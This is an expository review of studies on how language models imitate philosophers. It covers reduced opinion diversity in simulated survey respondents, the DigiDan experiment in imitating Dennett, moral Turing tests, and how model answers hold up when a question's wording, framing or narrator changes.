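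They also used principal component analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions along which people differ. In politics, one dimension might run from left to right, and someone's place on it would help predict their views on both tax and immigration. The first component is the weighted combination of answers that captures the most variation. The second captures the most of what remains, and so on.

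Six components captured 22.4% of the variation among the real philosophers and 28% to 34% among the simulated ones, so the simulated philosophers' views were somewhat easier to summarise. The most important questions in the first human component came from several fields and included whether there are true contradictions and whether a person could survive being uploaded to a computer. By contrast, GPT-4o's first component was mostly about the mind, and Claude's combined consciousness with arguments for God's existence. Shi and Haupt conclude that the models group questions by surface topic and rely on "lexical associations" instead of coherent philosophical reasoning.

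The missing answers are the most serious problem here, because a correlation can only be calculated from people who answered both questions. If the gaps were scattered at random, an average pair of questions would have only about ten such people (277 × 0.19 × 0.19). With ten people, two unrelated views can easily show a correlation of 0.3, so even a perfect simulation would match the human grid poorly. The first human component also looks unstable, since Shi and Haupt list its five most important questions twice and only two appear on both lists. Claude's combination of consciousness and God is not obviously superficial, because real physicalists tend to be atheists.

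The comparison is clearer in surveys with fuller data. Bang and colleagues tested three families of models on three American surveys and found that the models' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as those in the human samples. Lam and colleagues found that simulated Singaporeans' ethical views were too closely linked, but their views on immigration were not linked closely enough.

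In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) compared whole people instead of pairs of questions. For each real American in two surveys, they measured how far that person's 100 answers were from those of the most similar simulated person. They divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the same figure for the most similar real person, so a second sample of real people scores 1.00 and higher scores are worse. The six models they tested scored between 1.20 and 1.37. They also made up people by drawing each answer separately from the real frequencies, ignoring all links between questions. These made-up people scored 1.16 and 1.25 on the two surveys, better than every model on the same survey under the main settings.

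### Training a model on philosophers' answers

Shi and Haupt tried to improve Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimisation, a kind of fine-tuning that uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. They used philosophers' stances from the 2009 PhilPapers Survey as the preferred answers and inverted them to get the rejected ones. For example, if a philosopher accepted physicalism, the rejected answer was to reject it, and if they leaned towards it, the rejected answer was to lean against it. This gave 3,434 pairs from 226 philosophers.

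For each pair, training reduces the quantity

−log σ( β [ log(p₊ / q₊) − log(p₋ / q₋) ] ),

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the new model gives to the philosopher's stance and to its inverse, and q₊ and q₋ are the original model's probabilities for the same two answers. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β, here 0.1, controls how closely the new model has to stay to the original.

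After training, the overall mix of weak and strong correlations was 60% closer to the human mix on Shi and Haupt's measure. But disagreement fell further, with variance dropping from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions the model now gave the same answer for every philosopher. Disagreement rose on a few questions, though, and it rose a lot on functionalism about consciousness.

Shi and Haupt suggest that the model may have had too little data or fitted it too closely, or that the method favours a single "correct" answer. The formula gives some support to the last explanation. Suppose 70% of philosophers accept a view and 30% reject it, and nothing in the prompts distinguishes the two groups. The quantity is then lowest, on average, when σ(…) equals 0.7 for acceptance. With β at 0.1, this means multiplying the original odds of "accept" over "reject" by almost 5,000. Shi and Haupt's short training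 run would not have raised the odds that much, but it would have pushed the model towards "accept". The 2009 data also lacked explicit demographic details, so there was little in it to distinguish the two groups.

### Simulated physicists and philosophers of science

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, applied silicon sampling to the debate between scientific realists and instrumentalists. Realists hold that successful science describes the world as it really is, including things we can't see, such as electrons, while instrumentalists regard theories as tools for making predictions. In an earlier survey by Henne and colleagues, 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated 30 statements about this debate from 0 to 100. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera had GPT-3.5-turbo play each of the 535 respondents. The physicists' profiles gave their field, experience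 and type of research, while the philosophers' profiles gave the position they had declared in the debate.

The simulated and real averages differed by 8.4 points per statement for the physicists and 8.9 for the philosophers. OpenAI had released GPT-3.5-turbo before the survey came out, so the model can't have copied the results. GPT-4 and GPT-5-nano did about equally well on the physicists. The match for the philosophers is less impressive because the prompts already contained each philosopher's position.

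Here too, the simulated group's ratings varied less than the real ones, with standard deviations smaller by 14.7 points for the physicists and 12.2 for the philosophers. The real ratings were often spread across the whole scale or clustered at one end, whereas the model's formed a bell curve. This supports Shi and Haupt's main finding with different people, questions and models.

The simulated group was also less realist, by 7.7 points for the physicists and 5.6 for the philosophers. It was more coherent, scoring 7.7 points higher for the physicists and 5.0 higher for the philosophers on a scale from 0 to 50. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera remark that, if coherence measures a position's strength, one might "provocatively" call machines the better philosophers.

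Their coherence score doesn't justify this. It combines the ratings of the realist statements with the reversed ratings of the instrumentalist ones, and is higher when these numbers are closer together. Someone who rated every statement 50 would get a perfect score without taking a position. The model's higher coherence may therefore come partly from avoiding extreme ratings. That could also explain its weaker realism, since many real respondents gave the realist statements very high ratings.

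### Do models also argue alike in their own voice?

All these studies have a model imitate other people, and the imitation might itself cause the collapse. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) instead gave models a question and let them make their own arguments. The questions came from 195 *New York Times* debates, which included 1,039 short essays by human contributors. Five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each wrote as many essays on a question as the humans had, at a temperature of 1. The researchers picked one representative main argument for each model, and another AI model judged which arguments substantially overlapped.

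Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping essential hygiene and giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers made that argument. Others wrote about religious purification or how standards of hygiene differ between cultures.

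The comparison probably overstates the difference between humans and models. The newspaper invited its contributors, and editors presumably look for people who will say different things. Reducing each model to one representative argument also removes any variety among its own essays. But Kim and colleagues found that the models still repeated each other more among essays with the same main argument, where 41.0% of the humans' supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'.

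Asking for diverse essays helped a good deal. Depending on the model, between 45% and 82% of its main arguments were then unique among its own essays. But a typical model still found only about half of the arguments that the human writers had made. The topics were public debates about policy and society, so the figures may not hold for essays on free will. They do show that models can converge without role-play or a temperature of 0.

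### Imitating a philosopher and reasoning like one

Shi and Haupt's evidence is much weaker on whether the models can reason. Their prompt asks what a philosopher with a given career would answer and forbids any explanation, so it tests knowledge about the profession. Guessing philosophers' opinions well doesn't require understanding their arguments, and even a brilliant philosopher could be bad at it.

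The models' errors fit this description. They predicted individual philosophers' answers best on whether other minds exist, where nearly everyone agrees, and worst on immortality. In the philosophy of religion, the typical error was 0.19 for Claude and 0.69 for Llama 3.1 8B. Answering "agnostic" every time would have been more accurate than Llama's predictions, since that answer is never more than 0.5 from a philosopher's actual answer. Llama lacked information about who believes in God, which skill in assessing arguments for God's existence would not have supplied.

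The collapse also doesn't appear to be a sign of poor reasoning, because stronger models don't consistently suffer less from it. GPT-5.1 had the lowest variance of the seven models, well below that of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Kumagae and Kaneko found that simulated people clustered more closely around typical ones when the model was more powerful or reasoned more before each answer. More reasoning about what a philosopher of religion would say may just make a model more likely to answer "theism".

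## Can experts tell a model's philosophy from a philosopher's?

Shi and Haupt's prompts told the models little more than where each philosopher worked and what they specialised in. A model trained on nearly everything a philosopher has written can imitate them much more closely, and researchers can test the imitation by asking specialists to pick out the philosopher's own words. In the best-known experiment of this kind, which used GPT-3, specialists on Daniel Dennett picked his answer out of five only about half the time. GPT-3 is now several generations old. Later studies have used some newer models, but mostly on everyday moral questions and with judges who aren't philosophers.

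### How the Dennett experiment worked

Dennett was an American philosopher best known for his work on consciousness and free will. With his cooperation, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, fine-tuned the most powerful version of GPT-3 then available. They trained it on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles, about three million tokens, and called it DigiDan.

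They then wrote ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, free will and God. Dennett answered first, in 40 to 122 words per question. DigiDan's prompt put each question in the mouth of an interviewer and ended with Dennett's name, so that the model would continue in the first person. The researchers collected four answers to each question from the model at a temperature of 0.7.

Many demonstrations of language models rely on cherry-picking, generating many outputs and showing only the best. Schwitzgebel and his co-authors avoided this by discarding answers for reasons unrelated to their quality. They dropped any answer that was more than five words shorter than Dennett's, and cut longer ones at the first full stop after that point. They also dropped one answer for describing Dennett in the third person and one for being potentially offensive. They discarded no more than two answers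 for most questions, but needed 16 and 22 attempts for two that Dennett had answered at length. They also standardised the quotation marks and dashes, which might have revealed the source.

The 425 participants came from three groups:

- 25 experts on Dennett, whom Dennett or Strasser had nominated. Most had read more than a thousand pages of his work.
- 302 readers of Eric Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog, most of whom had graduate degrees in philosophy.
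- 98 people recruited online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Most had never heard of Dennett.

The experts and blog readers saw all ten questions, each with five answers in random order, and guessed which was Dennett's. The online participants saw five of the questions and guessed which answer came from "the actual human philosopher". Everyone also rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how much it resembled what Dennett, or a real philosopher, might say.

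### The results against the chance rate

With one correct answer among five, guessing would score 20% on average. The experts averaged 51%, far above chance but far below the 80% the researchers had predicted. The blog readers averaged 48%, which was not detectably worse than the experts. The online participants averaged 24%, too close to 20% to show that they could tell the difference. According to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, none of the experts got all ten questions right and only one got nine.

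A score of 51% would be no better than tossing a coin if there were two options, but here there were five. To compare tests with different numbers of options, suppose a judge recognises the right answer on a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. If the chance rate is c, the expected score is

a = k + (1 − k)c, so k = (a − c) / (1 − c).

The experts' 51% then corresponds to recognising Dennett's answer on about 39% of the questions, and the predicted 80% corresponds to recognising it on 75%. These figures are rough because they ignore partial knowledge, such as being able to rule out two bad answers.

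DigiDan's typical answer was much less convincing than Dennett's. The experts picked Dennett's answer 51% of the time. Their wrong guesses were spread over four machine answers per question, so they picked an average machine answer about 12% of the time. They gave Dennett's answers an average rating of 3.73 and DigiDan's 2.34. But DigiDan had four attempts at each question, and 31 of its 40 answers fooled at least one expert.

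### The question about robots

The experts did worst on a question about whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs, and whether a chess-playing machine's beliefs are just a convenient fiction while ours are something more substantial. The table paraphrases the five answers.

| Answer | Source | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| We have machines that store truths and derive new ones, but they lack beliefs because they can't act on them. The best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. | Dennett | 5 |
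| We could, and some existing robots may already qualify. A group at MIT is building robots whose skills, in simple settings, require us to describe them in cognitive terms. | DigiDan | 11 |
| Chess computers and people differ greatly, but not because the computer has some special kind of inner representation. Its representations are as fictional as anything else we might invent to explain its behaviour. | DigiDan | 8 |
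| It is possible but very difficult, though easier than many other problems in AI. | DigiDan | 1 |
| You should build a robot that can learn, reason and work out what it ought to do. | DigiDan | 0 |

Dennett had long argued that we can attribute beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour, which he called taking the "intentional stance". Experts who knew this would expect him to readily attribute them to robots, but his answer sounded strict. He later told the researchers he wished he had added a sentence, because he does regard chess computers as very limited agents with beliefs about where the pieces are.

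Some experts may therefore have chosen the wrong answer because they knew Dennett's work well. The test scored them on picking the answer he had written, but a machine answer could fit his published views better. In *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, Schwitzgebel (2025) writes that on one question the model arguably expressed Dennett's views more faithfully than Dennett himself, and he presumably means this one.

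The answer that eight experts chose argues that the computer has no special inner representations that people lack, though no one had suggested that it did. Schwitzgebel and colleagues think few humans would make this strange mistake, yet a third of the experts either didn't notice it or didn't think it ruled out Dennett.

### What gave the machine answers away

The experts did nearly as well as predicted on two questions, with 80% guessing correctly on the one about the philosopher David Chalmers's work and 76% on the one about the philosopher Jerry Fodor's. Dennett called them "Dave" and "Jerry", while DigiDan nearly always used their surnames. Some participants said afterwards that they had noticed this. This shows that they knew Dennett was friendly with both men, but it doesn't show which answer was better philosophy.

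The experts also did well on the nature of the self (72%) and on whether animals suffer (64%), where they seem to have relied more on style and content. One machine answer about animals said that you can't treat a dog badly, and then that you can treat a dog well or badly. The experts gave it 1.20, one of their two lowest ratings. The other went to an answer that called consciousness one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe. The online participants gave that answer 3.59, well above their average of 3.11 for Dennett's answers. They were judging whether a real philosopher might say it, and it's possible that one would, so their failure to spot the machine is weak evidence about the quality of its answers.

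Free will was the other question on which a machine answer beat Dennett's, by 11 experts to 8. Dennett replied that anyone who can ask for reasons, and consider whether they are persuasive, already has a kind of freedom they would hate to lose. The winning machine answer was only that there are several types of freedom, such as not being physically constrained. Compatibilists, of whom Dennett was one of the best known, commonly start with this point. The experts had recognised a familiar position, but the answer gave no argument for it. A less successful machine answer described the book *Freedom Evolves* as coming out next year, although it was published in 2003.

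### Copying and understanding

The researchers checked whether DigiDan, which was trained on Dennett's books, was repeating sentences from them. The plagiarism checker Turnitin found a 5% overlap between DigiDan's answers and Turnitin's whole collection of texts, which is ordinary for original work, and marked no passage as similar to the training text. The researchers also searched the training text for every run of six or more words in the answers and found 21 matches in 3,240 words, mostly stock phrases such as "of course it begs the question".

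With five-word strings, the researchers found 124 different matches for DigiDan, or about 3.8 per hundred words, and 18 for Dennett, or about 2.4 per hundred across his 745 words of answers. DigiDan therefore used Dennett's habitual phrasing slightly more often than he did, and the researchers suggest it might be a "supernormal" Dennett in this respect. These checks rule out substantial copying, but a model can reuse an idea without reusing its wording, as DigiDan probably did in its answer about free will.

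Schwitzgebel and colleagues treated the difficulty of telling DigiDan's answers from Dennett's as an indirect measure of the answers' quality, which by this measure was "often very high indeed". They did not conclude that DigiDan understood anything, and said it had no opinions about consciousness, God or animal suffering. They also warned that some of its answers were far from anything Dennett would endorse. They suggested that philosophers might use such a model as a source of ideas, generating many answers and keeping the interesting ones.

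Dennett told Vice that most of the machine answers were "pretty good", that a few were nonsense or got his views wrong, and that he would accept a few of the best as written. The linguist Emily Bender told Vice she was not surprised that a model fine-tuned on Dennett's writing sounded like him, and that the text meant nothing to the model.

### Moral Turing tests

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed that a judge should question a person and a machine by text and try to tell which is which. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and John Zinser suggested a version in which the conversation is about right and wrong. A machine might fail this test by giving better answers than the person, so they also proposed a comparative version, in which the judge decides whose answers are more moral.

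Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both versions with GPT-4. They asked GPT-4 and 68 students on an introductory philosophy course why ten acts were or weren't wrong, from robbing someone at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They used the best student answers and the first ones GPT-4 gave. In the first version, 286 American adults compared the answers in pairs without knowing that a machine had written any of them, and only seven suspected it. They judged GPT-4's answers better on seven of ten measures, including intelligence, fairness and trustworthiness, and found no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias.

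The researchers then told participants that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. Participants were right about 71% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. Seven in ten said the answers differed in word choice, and seven in ten said they differed in length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized the model's answers because they seemed better, though they acknowledge that they can't rule out style. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes even GPT-4's higher ratings to style.

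In another experiment, described in *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) tested the effect of changing the style. They collected short justifications for choices in 60 scenarios, including trolley problems, from 30 people and two GPT-3.5 models, which were already old when the study came out. New participants, who earned a small bonus for each correct guess, identified the source 64% of the time with the weaker model and 71% with the stronger one. The stronger model wrote more pedantically, often restating the question before answering it.

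The researchers then had GPT-3.5 shorten the weaker model's answers and add typing errors. These changes did not improve the reasoning, but detection fell in every type of scenario, to below 60% in the most personal dilemmas. Participants still did better than chance, partly because humans used the first person more often.

The last column of this table applies the correction for guessing to the main results of all three studies.

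| Judges | Human text by | Model | Chance rate | Correct | Share recognised (k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Dennett experts | Dennett | GPT-3, fine-tuned | 20% | 51% | 39% |
| 302 blog readers | Dennett | GPT-3, fine-tuned | 20% | 48% | 35% |
| 98 online participants | Dennett | GPT-3, fine-tuned | 20% | 24% | 5% |
| 286 American adults | Students | GPT-4 | 50% | 71% | 42% |
| 77 participants | Members of the public | GPT-3.5 (davinci-002) | 50% | 64% | 28% |
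| 76 participants | Members of the public | GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) | 50% | 71% | 42% |

By this measure, ordinary Americans identified GPT-4 about as often as Dennett experts identified Dennett. But a model's detection rate is a poor guide to its ability. GPT-4 was by far a stronger model than DigiDan, but it wrote in its default style, while DigiDan had been trained to sound like Dennett.

### A model against a professional ethicist

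The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared his advice on 50 dilemmas with GPT-4o's. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, 900 participants rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, while the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. *Scientific American* quotes the researchers' conclusion that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

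The ratings alone can't support that conclusion, because the raters were members of the public. They could say which advice they found more thoughtful, but they might have missed flaws that an ethicist would see. The model's training data may also have included some of the columns, as Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*.

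Meincke and colleagues dealt with both problems in a study that began in 2023. They used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper had published after GPT-4's release, and gave the model one of Appiah's replies as an example of his style. The judges included 17 experts, mostly academics, with some clergy. Eleven of them compared pairs of replies without being told who had written them, and preferred GPT-4's 55.5% of the time. With so few experts, the true figure could be anywhere from about 34% to 75%, so the study doesn't show that experts prefer the model's advice, and they may even strongly prefer Appiah's. A larger group of judges from the public preferred the model's advice 59.6% of the time.

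These tests measure preference rather than detection, but beliefs about the source affect preferences too. In a larger experiment, participants favoured a human adviser in 72.6% of choices before seeing any advice. After reading both replies, they favoured the human in 53.2% of choices when the authors' names were shown and 46.3% when they were not. Garcia and colleagues likewise found that people agreed less with justifications they believed came from a machine, whether or not a machine had written them.

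### What passing and failing show

When judges can't tell a model's text from a philosopher's, the features they noticed must be about equally common in both. The model may have reasoned as well as the philosopher, the passages may have contained too little reasoning for a difference to show, or the judges may not have known what to look for.

Readers also tend to make sense of whatever they are given. Dennett told Vice that we do this unintentionally, even when a text only seems meaningful, and that it can mislead us. By contrast, a commenter on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) doubted that a passage by Claude made sense at all when it was hard to follow, although difficult human authors had always seemed worth the effort. Someone who mistakes a muddled machine answer for Dennett's may therefore find depth in it.

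Experts in other fields have similar trouble. *Is it Cake or is it AI? (2026)*, a systematic review, includes a study in which 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not distinguish AI advice from expert advice. In another, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human-written ones. Short professional prose seems to show few signs of who or what wrote it, whatever the subject, so a model's ability to write a paragraph that experts mistake for a philosopher's is weak evidence of a specifically philosophical ability.

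Failing the test is also hard to interpret, because experts can identify a writer by details unrelated to the quality of the philosophy. A first name was enough to identify Dennett, and an excellent philosopher with a peculiar way of writing would fail every time. Developers can also remove much of a model's recognisable style. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) tested literary imitation in excerpts of up to 450 words. Fine-tuning a model on an author's complete works removed the model's usual quirks and brought its writing up to the level of expert writers.

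Having a third person rewrite every answer could reduce differences in style, but it could also change the content, because a slight change of wording can change a philosophical claim. In a post that Daily Nous quoted in July 2026, Eric Schwitzgebel argued that experts' word choices reflect sensitivities they may not be aware of, and that human experts still think "differently and better" than language models. If he is right, rewriting the answers would also remove some of the expertise.

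### Longer texts and conversations

A longer text gives a judge more evidence. Suppose each paragraph contains one independent hint that points to the right author 60% of the time. A judge who reads nine paragraphs and follows the majority of the hints will be right 73% of the time, and 85% with 25 paragraphs. Real hints are not independent, but the example shows how a model could nearly pass with single paragraphs and still be easy to spot in an article.

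Length also changes what a judge can look for. In a hundred words, a philosopher can state a view and perhaps one reason for it. In an article, the philosopher also has to use terms consistently, answer objections and reach a conclusion that the premises support. In a pilot study, Schwitzgebel and colleagues found that a smaller model could produce several hundred words that looked at first glance like extended argument, but they did not test whether experts could tell this text from a philosopher's. Judges who read many essays might also notice repetition, since Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same argument.

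In a conversation, an expert can choose each question in light of the last reply, so a memorised position helps less with each further question. After DigiDan's answer on free will, an expert could have asked which kind of freedom is worth having, and why the absence of physical constraint isn't enough. After the answer about chess computers, the obvious next question is whether human beliefs are fictions in the same sense. The expert could then have invented a case that neither Dennett nor anyone else had discussed and asked what follows.

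Schwitzgebel and colleagues stressed that their experiment was not a Turing test, and assumed that Dennett experts would have reliably identified the model in a proper one. One reason was that GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, about 1,500 words, and would lose track of a long discussion. Current models can handle far longer conversations, so the prediction may not hold for them. Judges could still recognize a model by the breadth of its knowledge, for instance if it discussed medieval logic and quantum physics with equal ease. To find out whether a model had failed because of its philosophy, researchers would need to ask the judges which replies they based their decisions on and why.

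## Do models keep their answer when the wording or the questioner changes?

Someone who thinks euthanasia is wrong should still think so when the question is worded differently or asked by someone who thinks it is fine. Researchers have therefore tested whether language models keep their answers when only the wording, the layout or the questioner's opinion changes. Recent models usually keep their answers after light rewording, but change them much more often when the answer format or the narrator changes. Professional philosophers aren't fully consistent either, so it is debatable how much we can infer from a changed answer. Most of the experiments use moral questions, so the results may not apply to other areas, such as the philosophy of time.

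### Counting agreement between wordings

Paraphrase consistency is how often a model gives the same answer to differently worded versions of one question. One way to measure it is to compare the answers for every pair of wordings. Suppose a researcher asks in ten ways whether we have free will, and the model answers yes seven times and no three times. Ten wordings form 45 pairs. Both answers are yes in 21 pairs (7 × 6 / 2) and both are no in 3 (3 × 2 / 2), so the answers agree in 24 of the 45 pairs, a consistency of 53%.

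An even split would give 20 agreeing pairs, or 44%, the lowest possible score for ten yes-or-no answers, so 53% is close to the bottom of the scale. Nine yeses and one no would score 80%. A researcher could also report the seven-to-three result as 70%, the share of wordings that drew the more common answer, or as a failure, because the ten answers were not all the same. Figures from different studies are comparable only if the researchers counted in the same way.

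A model may also change its answer when asked the same question twice in the same words. If it says yes 90% of the time whatever the wording, two of its answers will agree with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. Agreement of 82% between two wordings would then show no effect of wording. To separate this random variation from differences caused by wording, researchers either set the temperature to 0 or repeat the original question and measure how often the answer changes.

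### Two studies from 2024

Two early studies of rewording reached nearly opposite conclusions. The more sceptical one, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), gave ten models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". People who take the test must choose one of four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", none of which is neutral.

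When the prompt listed the options without insisting on a choice, four of the ten models never gave a valid answer. In a sample of the invalid answers, the model said 95% of the time that it had no opinion or could not express one, and 63% of the time it gave arguments for both sides. The researchers then tried to force a choice, and some of their prompts added that the user would lose their job if the model did not choose. This worked on some models and made others less likely to answer.

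One study reworded the opening question in ten ways for the two models that complied most, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, for instance by asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Mistral's answers contradicted each other on 14 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5's did on 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". The temperature was 0, so random sampling can't explain these differences.

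Röttger and colleagues also asked for free text, such as a blog post that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. The reverse never happened. This suggests that the multiple-choice format made the models more likely to agree with whatever they were shown, rather than that their opinions on each topic differed between formats.

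Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reported the more favourable results in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They tested GPT-4o and several open models, including Llama 3, on about 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics. They reworded questions, switched between multiple choice and free text, translated questions between English, Chinese, German and Japanese, and asked related questions on the same topic. The larger models were fairly consistent on all four tests. The 165 human participants took only the rewording and related-question tests, and the models were at least as consistent as they were on both.

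Consistency depended heavily on the topic. Moore and colleagues used a scale on which 0 means identical answers and about 0.46 means a complete reversal. Across related questions, Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. Some of this inconsistency may be reasonable, because a person can think euthanasia is wrong and still want it to be legal.

The comparison with people probably overstates how consistent the models are. For multiple-choice questions, Moore and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to each option, but for people they had only the final answers. A model whose probability of "yes" falls from 51% to 49% when the wording changes scores almost perfectly, although its preferred answer has changed, whereas a nearly undecided person who switches from yes to no is counted as completely reversing. This difference in scoring may also explain part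 of the disagreement with Röttger and colleagues, who looked only at final answers. The rest may be due to the models, since Mistral 7B is much smaller than those that did well in Moore and colleagues' study.

### Reversing yes and no

A more demanding test is to reverse the question, so that a consistent answer has to change from yes to no. In an example from 404 Media, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. If you answer no both when asked whether you would leave the call to help and when asked whether you would stay on it rather than help, you have contradicted yourself.

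Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, used such reversals to separate a preference for doing nothing from a preference for answering "no". Suppose a model has to leave in order to help, and it says yes to leaving 10% of the time and yes to staying 50% of the time. It chooses to help in 10% of cases with the first wording and 50% with the second. The average is 30%, which is below half and so shows a lean towards inaction. The 40-point gap shows a lean towards "no", because only the wording differs.

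*New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four experiments, the first of which put 13 moral dilemmas to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 Americans. The models preferred inaction more strongly than the people did. Unlike the people, they were also biased towards answering "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice. Both biases reappeared in a second experiment with 474 new participants and in a third with everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

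The last experiment compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, but the version with only pre-training and a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. Moore and colleagues likewise found that models with only pre-training were mostly more consistent than the assistants built from them. Training a model to be a helpful and cautious assistant thus seems to have caused some of the inconsistency. One possible reason is that "no" is usually the safer reply to someone considering something drastic.

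In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that earlier conclusions about which moral choices the models prefer therefore do not hold.

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested 16 newer models on 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just worked at a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree with the proposal that he "should rob the store", and separately that he "should not". They answered each version 30 times.

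The eight American commercial models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed 40% of the time that he should rob the store. But when the proposal was that he should not rob it, they disagreed 98% of the time, which taken literally means they almost never thought the robbery was wrong. The change in wording had a much smaller effect on these models across all 14 dilemmas, raising their apparent support for the action from 25% to 34%. For four small open models, apparent support rose from 24% to 77%.

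Some of these reversals are probably misunderstandings. The prompt did not explain what "disagree" referred to, so a model might have used it to mean that it disagreed with robbery. Elkins and Chun had people read 198 of the responses, including the reasons. Of 102 responses that the automatic count treated as support for the action, 39 did not support it, and in 25 of those the model's reasons opposed it. By the readers' count, support was 34% for the "should" wording and 26% for "should not", so the negative wording didn't increase support on average. But reversals in opposite directions could have cancelled out. The models' reasons contradicted their decisions in 32% of the small open models' responses and only 4.5% of the American models', so misunderstanding is unlikely to fully explain the American models' reversal on the robbery.

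Elkins and Chun also scored each model by the gap between its highest and lowest rates of support across four wordings. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash had gaps of about 18 percentage points, GPT-5.2 had 37, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 42 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had 71. Two of the wordings also mentioned the goal, as in "save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store". This draws attention to the daughter, so changing the answer in response to those wordings is less clearly a mistake. Reasoning before answering seems to narrow the gap. Grok 4.1 had a gap of 47 points without it and 20 with it.

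### The same story told differently

The largest of the recent experiments used 2,939 posts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge whether the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was at fault. They then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrite the posts. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that the central conflict was unchanged in all of them.

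The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed. The last three rows come from a smaller sample of 100 original posts, where only the instructions changed.

| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen 2.5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (three runs not all the same) | 3.9 | 6.2 | 13.4 | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.3 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| A remark that favours one side | 12.1 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
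| Point of view | 17.2 | 22.8 | 27.0 | 30.2 | 24.3 |
| Explanation before the verdict | 21 | 13 | 27 | 30 | 22.8 |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 39 | 11 | 19 | 21 | 22.5 |
| No instructions to give a verdict | 47 | 53 | 51 | 69 | 55 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that trivial edits made no more difference than asking again. However, the first row counts a post as unstable if any of three runs differed, which is more likely than a single new answer differing from the usual one. If a model is evenly divided between two verdicts, its answers will differ across three runs 75% of the time, but a single new answer will differ from its usual verdict only 50% of the time. Trivial edits therefore probably had a small effect of their own, most clearly for GPT-4.1.

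Changing the point of view has a much larger effect. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27% of the verdicts, and a new first-person version without the forum's slang changed 21%. Blame also tended to move from one person to everyone or no one. A reader might have some reason to judge a third-person version differently, because it sounds like a neutral summary, while a first-person account on a forum invites questions about what the narrator has left out.

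The changes in the next two rows are harder to excuse, because the model read the same story and instructions in a different arrangement. Moving the instructions to the system prompt, the part of the input that developers use for standing instructions, changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts. The last row is less reliable because, without instructions, the models gave ordinary advice, and another AI model had to infer a verdict from it. When two people did the same for 100 replies, they agreed on only 66%. Still, the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator fell from 38% to 9%, too large a drop for misclassification alone to explain. A model that judges a user harshly in an experiment may therefore be supportive when the same person asks for help.

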